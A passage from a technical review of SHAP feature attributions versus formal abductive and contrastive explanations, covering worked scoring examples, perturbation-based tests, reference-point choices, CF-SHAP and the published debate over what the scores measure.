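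A ranking takes far more computation than a single explanation. The following estimate, made for this reference, applies nuSHAP's settings to the three-digit networks but replaces the sample with formal tests of sufficiency. In the worst case, estimating every score to within 0.0015 takes about 650,000 random orders of the pixels. Fixing more pixels cannot undo a guarantee, so a binary search can find the decisive pixel in each order with about ten tests, for a total of 6.5 million. The search times above imply roughly 0.25 to 0.6 seconds per test, so one image would take between 19 and 45 days. A tolerance of 0.01 would cut this to about a day or less, but 0.01 is almost eight times the average score of a pixel.

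For larger networks, researchers use the distance-restricted explanations described earlier, which hold only within a chosen radius of the input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that finding a minimal one still requires many queries to a verification program. *FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh, Ducoffe, Bassan and Katz, reduces the work by calculating bounds on the network's output for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds rule out a change of prediction, the method can discard features without testing them one at a time in a fixed order.

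Such bounds can be too loose to show that a feature is unnecessary, so the result may be larger than a minimal explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues use adversarial attacks to measure the worst-case gap in size, which an optional second step can narrow. They describe *FAME* as the first method that scales to large neural networks while reducing the size of explanations. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than with an earlier method, VERIX+, on medium-sized and large networks.

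These methods produce one explanation per input. Formal feature attribution requires many per input, and AxFi requires the contrastive explanations and their adversarial examples. The only neural network in the ranking experiments above is the MNIST network explained with nuSHAP, where sufficiency meant agreement with about 2,900 sampled inputs per image. None of those experiments compares SHAP with a formal ranking of a neural network's features that accounts for all possible inputs.

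Formal explanations restricted to a radius of the instance would not fill this gap alone, because SHAP scores usually average over inputs from the whole training set, most of which lie outside the radius. A feature could be irrelevant near the instance and still strongly affect the average. To compare the rankings fairly, researchers would have to compute SHAP scores over the same small region as the formal explanations.

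## Tests that change the top-ranked features

Researchers can also test a SHAP ranking without computing a second one, by changing the top-ranked features and checking whether the decision changes. A ranking can fail this test even when the SHAP scores are exact and the model is only a weighted sum, as in a scoring model constructed for this report.

A lender gives each applicant 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ points, where each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise, and approves anyone with at least 7 points. In the population, 90% of people have feature 1, 10% have feature 2 and 10% have feature 3, independently of one another. An applicant with all three features has 12 points. Without feature 1, the applicant would have 6 points and be refused. Without just one of features 2 and 3, the applicant would have 9 points and still be approved. Yet the SHAP scores for the applicant's total are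 0.6 for feature 1 and 2.7 for each of the others.

### Distance from the population and distance from the threshold

For a weighted sum with weights *wᵢ*, the SHAP score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,\bigl(a_i-\mathbf{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

A feature's Shapley value measures how far the feature moves this applicant's total from the population's average. Nearly everyone has feature 1, so having it barely sets the applicant apart. An attack depends instead on how far the applicant's total is above the cutoff. That margin is 5 points, and feature 1 is the only feature worth more than that.

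The example works without finely tuned numbers, because feature 1 ranks last whenever more than 55% of people have it. Feature 1 also ranks last when the scores explain the decision instead of the total. It then scores 0.07, and each of the others scores 0.38.

All three features are relevant here, because the minimal adversarial examples remove either feature 1 or both of the others. The ranking therefore contains no reversal of the kind counted earlier, and its fault only shows under more specific tests. Removing the top two features together changes the decision, but they are not the smallest set that can do so, since removing feature 1 is enough. The full order also doesn't match what an attacker would need, because feature 1 is ranked last even though it is the only feature that can reverse the approval by itself.

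The reference points are what matter. The table shows the SHAP scores of the same total for the same applicant, compared with different people.

| Compared with | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| The median person, who has only feature 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone the model refuses | 0.72 | 2.96 |
| Someone with none of the features | 6 | 3 |
| The nearest refused applicant, who lacks only feature 1 | 6 | 0 |

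*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a similar effect in a lending-style setting. An applicant's age of 30 appeared highly important, probably because 30 was low compared with the other ages in the vendor's data. The importance also changed with simple choices such as how to encode a category.

### Whether the top features can change the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make the most direct criticism of SHAP on this point in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. Their contrastive explanations of decisions let each feature change only to one preset value, such as the population mean.

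In the first example, the input has all three features. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, where Aᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. With an input that has none of the features as the baseline, the SHAP scores are 6, 6 and 10, so feature 3 ranks first. But feature 3 adds to the score only when feature 1 or 2 is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1, so feature 3 can never affect the decision.

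Explaining the decision instead of the score solves that problem and gives the features importance scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors show that three different rules produce these same importance scores.

| The system acts if | SHAP scores | Sets whose removal reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or feature 2 is present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {1, 2} |
| Features 1 and 2 are both present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {1} and {2} |
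| All three are present, or only feature 1, or only feature 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {1}, {2} and {3} |

In the last rule, feature 3 scores 0 through the same kind of cancellation described earlier, although losing it alone reverses the decision.

SHAP does better in their case studies than in these examples. In one, a logistic regression trained on Lending Club data predicted defaults from 12 features, and a simulated lender refused anyone with a default probability above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for four refused loans. The study lists the reversing sets for two of the four when features return to their average values, and in both cases the loan amount is enough by itself, so the top feature passed the test. The SHAP scores didn't show the other reversing sets. One applicant had six sets in total and the other had 15, and the loan amount was the only set they shared.

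The scores also did not reflect a change in the rule. When the researchers let only the loan amount and income vary for one applicant, each feature got a SHAP score of 0.5, and changing either was enough for approval. If the cut-off had been 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant would have needed to change both, but each score would still have been 0.5.

The result also depends on the replacement values. One applicant asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than a regression predicted for similar approved applicants. With the predicted values as replacements, none of the sets of features that reversed a refusal included the loan amount, and low income alone explained all four refusals.

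A second case study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people, with 10,822 pages as features. The system sent an advertisement to the 1% of users it judged most likely to be over 50. One of them was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Across five runs, the SHAP tool put eight different pages in the top three, and only Paul McCartney's appeared every time. The researchers take this as a sign that the tool is unreliable with many features. But those eight include all five pages that the researchers list as able to reverse the decision if the user had not liked that one page. So although the order was unstable, the top three repeatedly included pages that could change the decision. A small loss of evidence was enough to change it because the model gave this user a probability of 42%, against a cut-off of 41.1%.

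The third study based its decisions on the product of two models' predictions, one for the chance that a household would donate and one for the amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts was in all six sets of features that reversed the decision, although its SHAP score for the predicted amount was negative. This result is weaker evidence about rankings, because the SHAP scores explained each prediction separately, while the sets explained the decision.

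### Necessity, sufficiency and rank

Individual cases cannot show how often the top features fail. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this on three datasets about income and credit, using 200 test instances from each. They took the features that SHAP and LIME ranked first, second and third and ran two tests on each:

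- For necessity, they let only that feature change and searched for inputs with a different prediction. The score is the share of the requested inputs that the search found.
- For sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let all the others change. The score is the drop in the search's success compared with letting everything change.

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. On German Credit, which has 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three was at most 50% and often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always altered the prediction. Sufficiency was near zero on both German Credit and the Adult income data.

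These results are weaker evidence against the ranking than they seem. Changing seventeen features together will usually beat changing one, however good the ranking is, so a fairer comparison would be with the best single feature. The researchers also asked for up to eight distinct altered inputs at a time, and a feature with two possible values has only one alternative, so it can supply at most one of the eight. A sufficiency of zero is normal when no single feature guarantees the prediction. In the scoring model, guaranteeing approval requires feature 1 and one of the others, so each feature alone would fail the sufficiency test, whatever its rank.

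The evidence on feature order favours SHAP. Necessity generally fell from the first-ranked feature to the third. The same pattern held for SHAP on a 222-feature neural network that predicted hospital admissions, whereas LIME's third feature produced almost twice as many altered inputs as its first. But the test covers only the top three ranks and averages over instances, so it cannot show that the order was right for any one person.

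To save time, Mothilal and colleagues also had SHAP compare each instance with the median of the data, which they acknowledge may limit its performance. In the scoring model, the median person has feature 1, and the score of that feature falls to exactly 0. The same thing happens in their own small example, where a model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1 in the instance. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 changes the output, but SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0 with a median reference, compared with 0.28 when the reference is the training data.

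*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the same two tests to assessing prospects in petroleum exploration. It compares the average necessity and sufficiency of the features that SHAP and LIME rank first, second, third and lower, and proposes that in an ideal ranking both should decrease from the top-ranked feature down.

No ranking can meet that standard if necessity and sufficiency put the features in different orders. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured how closely the two orders agree for features that language models cite as reasons for their decisions. It does not test SHAP, but the problem is the same. For each response, the study ranked the three cited features by each criterion and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The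 mean was between 0.18 and 0.35 when the models recommended advisors, and between 0.38 and 0.87 when they monitored prompts. A ranking that perfectly matched one criterion would therefore often have disagreed with the other.

### Whether the top features are the fewest

A harder test is to remove features in SHAP order until the prediction changes, then compare the number removed with the smallest number that would have changed it. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) turned this removal procedure into a search method called SHAP-C in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. They tried it on 13 datasets of texts and of behaviour such as films watched or pages liked. They removed a feature by setting it to zero, as if the person had never watched the film.

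Trying every combination to find the smallest set is rarely practical. For one MovieLens user who had watched 34 films, an exhaustive search took almost two hours to find the smallest set that changed the predicted gender, which contained six films. The researchers instead compared SHAP-C with SEDC, which repeatedly extends whichever set has moved the model's score furthest. SEDC provably finds the smallest set for linear models. They also included a random method, which chose features in random order but skipped those that did not lower the score.

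For linear models, SHAP-C needed the same median number of features as SEDC on all 13 datasets. The table shows the cases with the largest contrasts. The medians cover only instances for which SEDC, SHAP-C and a similar method based on LIME all found a set of at most 30 features.

| Dataset and type of model | SEDC | SHAP order | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news, linear | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Facebook, linear | 3 | 3 | 8 |
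| Libimseti (a dating site), linear | 3 | 3 | 29 |
| YahooMovies, non-linear | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Facebook, non-linear | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Libimseti, non-linear | 2 | 5 | 19 |

The linear result has a simple explanation. SHAP-C compares each instance with an input of all zeros, and the test removes features by setting them to zero. If the reference value of feature *i* is *rᵢ* and the model is a weighted sum, then returning a set *S* of features to their reference values lowers the score by

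$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,(a_i-r_i)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

Removing the *k* features with the largest SHAP scores therefore lowers the model's score at least as much as removing any other *k* features. If the prediction depends on whether the score passes a threshold, removing features in this order reverses it with the fewest removals. The scoring model also fits this rule. Compared with someone who has none of the features, its SHAP scores are 6, 3 and 3, and the top feature alone is the smallest set whose removal reverses the prediction.

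The guarantee requires that the model be additive and that the test move features to the same values that SHAP used as a reference. For non-additive models, the evidence is mixed. On the non-linear Libimseti model, SHAP order needed more than twice as many features as SEDC, but on Facebook it needed fewer. SEDC stopped after its first solution and could run out of steps, so it does not establish the true minimum for these models. Ramon and colleagues show that SHAP order usually gives small sets of features on sparse data but sometimes misses smaller ones.

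Sampling error caused some outright failures. On a fraud-detection dataset, SHAP-C explained only 82% of the linear model's predictions and 75% of the non-linear model's, because the SHAP tool gave every feature a score of zero in the larger instances. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the share explained to as much as 100%.

### The smallest change within the chosen features

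Replacing a feature with a fixed value can make a test favour features whose original values are far from it. If a picture's pixels are replaced with black, for example, bright pixels look important but a black dog does not. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) avoid choosing a replacement by looking for the smallest change that alters the prediction while changing only certain features.

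If a ranking is good, a small change to only its top features should be enough to change the model's prediction, while a change to only the remaining features should have to be large. The researchers measured the smallest sufficient change of each kind for different numbers of top features, then summarised each set of results as the area under a curve, averaged over 100 examples. They measured changes by Euclidean length and estimated the smallest one with a standard search, so the true minimum may be smaller. The models were neural networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet) and questions by topic (Yahoo! Answers).

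| Data | Features allowed to change | SHAP | Random order | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-ranked (lower is better) | 101.5 | 193.8 | 91.7 |
| MNIST | The rest (higher is better) | 75.5 | 64.4 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet | Top-ranked (lower is better) | 60.0 | 56.1 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet | The rest (higher is better) | 18.3 | 18.0 | 27.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Top-ranked (lower is better) | 3.34 | 7.64 | 2.91 |
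| Yahoo! Answers | The rest (higher is better) | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

On digits and text, SHAP's top features had to move about half as far as randomly chosen ones to change the prediction. On photographs, they did slightly worse than random ones. Ranking features by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature at the instance itself, did better than SHAP in every comparison. A method that Hsieh and colleagues designed for these two measures did better still, which they say is to be expected.

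The dummy axiom partly explains the gap on digits. When SHAP uses a single reference point, any feature that already has the reference value gets an exact score of 0, because fixing it changes nothing. The researchers used zero, meaning black, as the reference, so every black pixel scores 0. But some black pixels matter to the prediction, since turning them white can make a 7 look like a 9.

This explanation is less likely for photographs, where few pixels are completely black. Hsieh and colleagues describe the SHAP scores there as noisy, which suggests estimation error. They also ran a more conventional test that replaced the top pixels with random values. SHAP did best on ImageNet, scoring 143 against 315 for a random order (lower is better). They suspect that it had found pixels that are vulnerable to alteration but have no visible meaning. Even so, the same rankings that did best when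 the pixels changed a lot did no better than chance when they changed a little.

These tests reveal little about the formal criteria, because a Euclidean measure favors features that need to change only slightly. The earlier example with two real-valued features showed that the nearest adversarial example can involve changing a formally irrelevant feature. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also raises the objection that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's distribution. Formal explanations deliberately include such inputs because their guarantees cover every possible input, but a reader who cares only about realistic cases may not want unrealistic inputs to affect which features count as important.

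### Reference points on the other side of the decision

If the reference population causes the disagreement, choosing different reference points should reduce it. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* with CF-SHAP, which computes SHAP scores for each person the model refuses relative to the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model accepts.

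Comparing an applicant with everyone who got the other decision is not enough to move feature 1 out of last place in the scoring model. It still scores 0.72 against 2.96, because 88% of the people the model refuses have feature 1, and most of them are refused because they lack the two rare features. The nearest refused applicant lacks only feature 1, so when that person is the reference, all the attribution goes to feature 1.

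Albini and colleagues tested the idea on boosted trees trained on two credit datasets and one about wine quality. They assumed that a person changes only the *k* features with the highest positive scores, moving each in a suggested direction until the decision changes. They measured the total distance moved in percentiles of the training data. This tests whether moving the top features can change the decision over a short total distance, which does not necessarily mean changing the fewest features.

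The table compares CF-SHAP with the strongest ordinary version of SHAP, which uses everyone with the opposite prediction as the reference. Each figure is the percentage of people for whom CF-SHAP required a smaller change minus the percentage for whom it required a larger one.

| Features allowed to change | HELOC (home equity loans) | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
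| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

CF-SHAP did better whenever two or more features could change, but slightly worse on both credit datasets when only its first-ranked feature could change. Some of its advantage may come not from its ranking but from suggesting a direction of change for each person, while the ordinary versions of SHAP used one direction per feature for everyone.

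The number of neighbours made a large difference. With one neighbour and five changeable features, CF-SHAP trailed by 31.7 points on HELOC, and with 1,000 neighbours it trailed by 37.0 points on wine. A single neighbour shows only one way to change the decision. In the scoring model, comparing the applicant with only the nearest refused applicant gives features 2 and 3 scores of 0, although losing both would also reverse the approval.

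Taking this idea to its limit connects SHAP exactly with the formal scores. The following argument was worked out for this report. Suppose the reference points are all the minimal adversarial examples of an instance, weighted equally, and SHAP explains the prediction indicator. When one of these examples is the reference, restoring any feature it changes brings back the original prediction, because the example is minimal. The changed features therefore share the credit equally, as they do in the AxFi score.

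If there are *n* contrastive explanations and *M* minimal adversarial examples, averaging over the examples gives

$$\phi_i=\frac{n}{M}\,\text{AxFi}_i$$

These SHAP scores are the AxFi scores multiplied by a constant, so they rank the features identically and give 0 to exactly the irrelevant features. In the scoring model, feature 1 gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/4. The scores come from the same Shapley formula that put feature 1 last, and only the reference points and the output being explained differ.

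CF-SHAP can still give irrelevant features non-zero scores. It explains the model's numerical output, and it compares the applicant with neighbours from the training data, who may differ from the applicant in many ways that don't affect the decision. But these neighbours are real people, whereas a minimal adversarial example may have a combination of values that no applicant has.

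## What the disagreement means for attribution methods

The same Shapley formula can rank features exactly as a formal score does or rank the decisive feature last, depending on the output being explained and the inputs used for comparison. Some researchers conclude that SHAP scores are misleading and that findings based on them should be re-examined. Others hold that the scores measure something other than relevance, so disagreement is unsurprising. Another view is that the Shapley value is sound but SHAP applies it to the wrong characteristic function.

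### The case for each view

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on the SHAP tool. A feature that determines a prediction by itself can have a Shapley value of zero, and SHAP's estimates add further errors. For most models, researchers cannot compute the exact values to check whether a particular ranking is affected. Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who defend SHAP by citing its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour.

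A finding that researchers have confirmed in some other way does not depend on the SHAP score that first suggested it. Findings that rest on a score alone, especially a low one, most need checking. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Liu and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the rules that decide which patients may enter a clinical trial, and concluded that rules with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". A value near zero can also mean that effects in opposite directions cancelled.

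Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) give the best statement of the view that disagreement is to be expected, in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They treat an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as a mean or a median summarises a set of incomes. No single statistic answers every question, and people often misread even simple ones, for example by taking a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues consider it the same kind of error to believe that a zero attribution means the feature is irrelevant.

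This is only a partial defence of SHAP. Bordt and colleagues also say that feature attribution methods lack a clear interpretation. The methods are all presented as showing which features are important, yet they give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Counterfactual explanations have a clearer interpretation because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. The argument from disagreement also counts against the scores built from formal explanations, which can rank the same features in opposite orders, but not against the abductive and contrastive explanations themselves.

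*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to naming the question that SHAP scores together address, which is why the model gave this output and not its average output. Kumar and colleagues doubt that many people want to know this, since the average may be an output that no input produces. In the lending example, the average is 3/4, but the rule outputs only 0 or 1.

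The remaining view keeps the Shapley value and replaces the characteristic function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes the known failures solely to the characteristic functions that researchers have used. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says more generally that every application of the Shapley value needs a characteristic function suited to it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), on measuring responsibility for the answers to database queries, suggests that its own measures, which also derive from the Shapley value, could avoid the theoretical drawbacks of SHAP scores.

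Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva hold both this view and the first, which are compatible because one concerns past findings and the other concerns what to use next. Their diagnosis has changed, however. The 2023 version of *Explainability is Not a Game* suggested that the calculation counts some sets of features that it should leave out. The corrected SHAP scores count the same sets and still give zero to every irrelevant feature and to no others, so counting every set cannot be the cause by itself.

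Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem takes the characteristic function as given, so it cannot settle which one to use. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that the theorem is false as they stated it, and gives a modified version that holds.

### Whether an irrelevant feature should score zero

The dummy axiom requires zero attribution only for features that never change the worth of any set they join. Which features these are depends on the game. In the corrected game, where a set is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not, they are exactly the irrelevant features.

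In the SHAP game, a feature also changes a set's worth whenever it shifts the average output, so fewer features are dummies. The dummy axiom holds in both games, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who wants irrelevant features to score zero needs a separate argument that the score should measure relevance.

Huang and Marques-Silva look for that argument in two promises Štrumbelj and Kononenko made in 2010: that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output. Huang and Marques-Silva say that their examples disprove both, if "influence" and "effect" have their ordinary meanings.

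Non-zero scores for irrelevant features break the first promise only if "no influence" means irrelevance, which is the point in dispute. Zero scores for relevant features break the second promise even without formal explanations. In the earlier model where x₃ selects which of two other features to output, x₃ scores 0 only because its positive and negative effects cancel. These effects occur in the SHAP game itself, but the score doesn't show them. The zeros are therefore a stronger objection than the non-zero scores, although the zeros were much rarer in the exact counts.

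Kumar and colleagues object to a different axiom, additivity. Without additivity, the Shapley value is not unique. A rule that gives each dummy feature its own worth and splits the rest equally among the other features also meets the remaining axioms. Adding two games has no obvious meaning for most models, and a game theory textbook that Kumar and colleagues quote calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

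Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Unless every input is known, the expected output is 0, so all features get equal Shapley scores whatever their values. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. Raising the first by 0.1 increases the output by 1%, while raising the second by 0.1 doubles it. Equal scores make sense as a measure of what happens when a feature returns to its average, since either change reduces the output to 0, but they don't show the effect of a small change.

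Marques-Silva's group has responded to this earlier criticism mainly by distinguishing it from the group's own. *Explainability is Not a Game* lists the paper by Kumar and colleagues among works about practical tools that estimate SHAP scores, rather than works about how the scores are defined. This understates the criticism, because the multiplication example uses exact values, which a better tool would not change.

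### Whether an opposing feature is important

Most of the worst reversals in the exact counts involve a feature whose value works against the prediction. Whether such a feature should rank high depends on how the reader plans to use the list.

For the approved applicant with a steady income and debts, whether the debts matter depends on the question. They are a wrong answer if she asks what secured her approval, but they matter a great deal if the lender asks how secure the approval is, because if she lost her income, she would be refused with the debts but approved without them. The formal explanations of her case, both {x₁}, do not show this. One would also have to explain the prediction for the same applicant without debts, where either feature guarantees approval.

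An opposing feature can therefore be worth reporting, but in a separate list from the features that support the prediction. Ranking by absolute value merges the two groups, so readers may think the top feature produced the outcome. Separate lists would prevent that mistake with no drawback, but not every error, because a supporting feature can also be irrelevant when an opposing one blocks its effect.

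### Which inputs should count

SHAP scores, unlike formal explanations, depend on how common each feature value is. An example that Kumar and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates the difference. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle has long wings, people prefer to mention the temperature because it was necessary, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the prediction among all three causes conflicts with this preference.

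In an example worked out for this reference, a beetle has both mutations and is kept at the right temperature. One of its abductive explanations consists of the temperature and the first mutation, and the other consists of the temperature and the second mutation, so only the temperature is in both.

| How common the values are | SHAP score of temperature | SHAP score of each mutation |
|---|---|---|
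| Each is present in half of all beetles, independently | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 90% of beetles live at the temperature and 10% have each mutation | 0.07 | 0.38 |

In the first population, the SHAP ranking matches the human preference. In the second, nearly all beetles live at the right temperature, so temperature barely distinguishes this beetle from the rest and ranks last. Both rankings are calculated correctly. A biologist who wants to know why this beetle is unusual needs the second ranking, while one who wants to prevent long wings would do better with the formal explanation.

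Feature combinations that never occur pose a harder problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a model trained on two measurements and a third feature that is their product. If SHAP varies the features independently, it evaluates the model on inputs where the third feature is not the product of the other two. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs there still affect the scores. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the SHAP scores make the models look fair.

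The alternative is to vary the other features only in ways that fit the fixed ones. This requires a separate probability distribution for every set of features, and it gives credit to features the model never uses. Some auditors want such features to get credit, because this can expose a stand-in for a protected attribute. But the scores then depend on which columns the dataset includes. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, each is independently 1 half the time, and both are 1 in the instance. Each scores 3/8. If the dataset also has a column C that always equals B, the scores become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, although no prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason alone.

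Formal explanations face the same dilemma. Suppose a model outputs x₃, and in real data x₃ is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If an explanation must hold for every combination of feature values, x₃ is the only relevant feature for the instance (1, 1, 1). If it must hold only for realistic combinations, fixing x₁ and x₂ also guarantees the output, so all three features are relevant even though the model doesn't use x₁ or x₂.

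*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated (collinear). The proof requires only the Rashomon property, which broadly means that equally good models can rely on different features. A formal score would not avoid this problem, because if two equally accurate models use different features from a correlated pair, a score that is faithful to each model must change when one model replaces the other.

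### Class, probability or number

Some disagreement disappears once both methods explain the same output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* tested a simple fix, running the SHAP tool on the prediction indicator instead of the model's own output. On six small trees with 112 instances in all, the ordinary tool produced 43 cases where an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one, while the modified tool produced none.

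The repair adds almost no running time, so it is an easy improvement when the question is about the predicted class. But the six trees came from earlier work on classifiers whose class numbers distort the average. For a model that outputs only 0 or 1, the prediction indicator is either the model itself or one minus the model, so the repair doesn't change the absolute value of any score, and the reversals found among functions of four binary features would all remain.

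Formal explanations of numerical outputs also require choosing how large a difference counts as a change, and this choice can change which features count as relevant. In an example from the same paper, a regression model outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, 3/2 at (0, 1) and −1/2 at (0, 0), and the instance is (1, 1). The paper treats outputs as similar if they differ by at most a tolerance of 0.5, and concludes that only x₁ is relevant. By that definition, however, 3/2 is similar to 1, so the prediction changes only at (0, 0). Fixing either feature at its value in the instance is then enough to guarantee the prediction, so both are relevant. The published conclusion is correct for any smaller tolerance.

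When a model outputs a probability, almost any change to a feature it uses will move that probability a little. Unless small changes in the probability are ignored, nearly every such feature counts as relevant. A hospital that ranks patients by risk cares about these changes, and a feature's average contribution summarizes them reasonably well. An applicant who was refused a loan cares only whether the probability crossed the approval threshold.

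### How the critics answer objections

In October 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva replied to the main objections to their work. One was that their definition of relevance is arbitrary. They replied that logicians have used it since the 1990s to study abduction, which means inferring what would explain an observation. They also noted that every irrelevant feature would remain irrelevant if only the abductive explanations with the fewest features counted.

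That is true, but some relevant features would become irrelevant. If the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, only the first has the fewest features, so features 2 and 3 would become irrelevant. A score of 0 for feature 2 would no longer be an error, and a non-zero score would become one. The definition's long history shows that it is a serious one, but not that people mean this when they ask which features are important.

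Shapley values based on a reference input can give every irrelevant feature a score of 0. The end of the previous section showed that this happens when the minimal adversarial examples are the reference points and the prediction indicator is the output. Huang and Marques-Silva, responding to the suggestion that other versions of the Shapley value might do better, say that reference-based scores caused even more trouble in their first experiments, but this cannot be true of every choice of reference.

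Huang and Marques-Silva answer the complaint about contrived examples by citing the reversals in published trees and in diagrams built from public datasets, and the principle that one counterexample refutes a theory. They add that anyone who thinks some types of classifier are safe should prove it. But few users of SHAP make a universal claim. The measured rates, which ran from 11.5% to 33.3% of instances across those trees and diagrams, are more useful than the principle for judging how far to trust a particular ranking.

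Huang and Marques-Silva's most important reply is to the suggestion that SHAP scores and formal explanations simply measure different things. They point to models in which a crucial feature scores 0, while a feature that plays no role in any explanation or minimal adversarial example has the largest score. They write that they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning in such cases that did not mislead decision-makers.

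SHAP scores do have such a meaning, at least for simple models. In a weighted sum, a feature's score is the amount by which it moves this instance's total away from the average, and people who understand this need not be misled by the score. The reply is much stronger as a point about how people read the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what the SHAP tool shows and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. In fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, managers judged a model useful because its list of important features matched their intuitions.

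A newer defence of SHAP is that experts can check a ranking before anyone relies on it. Létoffé and colleagues call such checks error-prone for complex models. An expert who approves a ranking because it looks familiar will miss the cases where the model does something unexpected.

### What the scores can reveal about a model's behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues, who are not part of Marques-Silva's group, reach a negative result without using formal explanations. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the output minus the average output. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input.

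Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature, x, which follows a standard normal distribution. The output is 2 − (x − 1)², which averages 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2, so the score is also 2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, even though the positive score might suggest that raising x would increase the output.

Completeness requires the score in this case to equal the output at x = 1 minus the average output over everyone. Changing the model only at values far from 1 can therefore produce any score. One could also make the output rise steadily through x = 1 and adjust the distant values until the score is 2 again, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish this model from the original.

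The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose that a user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves when one feature varies within some distance of the instance. The model may be any member of a class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks with ReLU units do, and some of the reference data must lie outside that distance. For any rule that decides from the scores,

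$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where both rates refer to the worst model of each kind. A coin toss achieves a total of exactly 1.

This is a statement about the worst case, so a score could still be informative about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. In one family of models, the output is *a*xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and they conclude that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of models. With *n* = 2 and a feature whose mean is 0 and mean square is 0.6, the rate is 30%. But the stated range does not hold for every choice of reference. With 0.9 as the single reference value, which meets the condition in their proposition, the rate is about 1%.

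Their experiments used small neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature, they varied the value by up to 10% of its range and tested whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

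The questions were local, while SHAP averages over the whole population, so its poor results are consistent with the view that it measures something else. The results still matter because people use SHAP to decide which way to move a feature. Formal scores might not pass the same tests either. The theorem does not apply to corrected SHAP scores, which add up to 1 whatever the output is, but a high corrected score does not show which way to move a feature, or how far.

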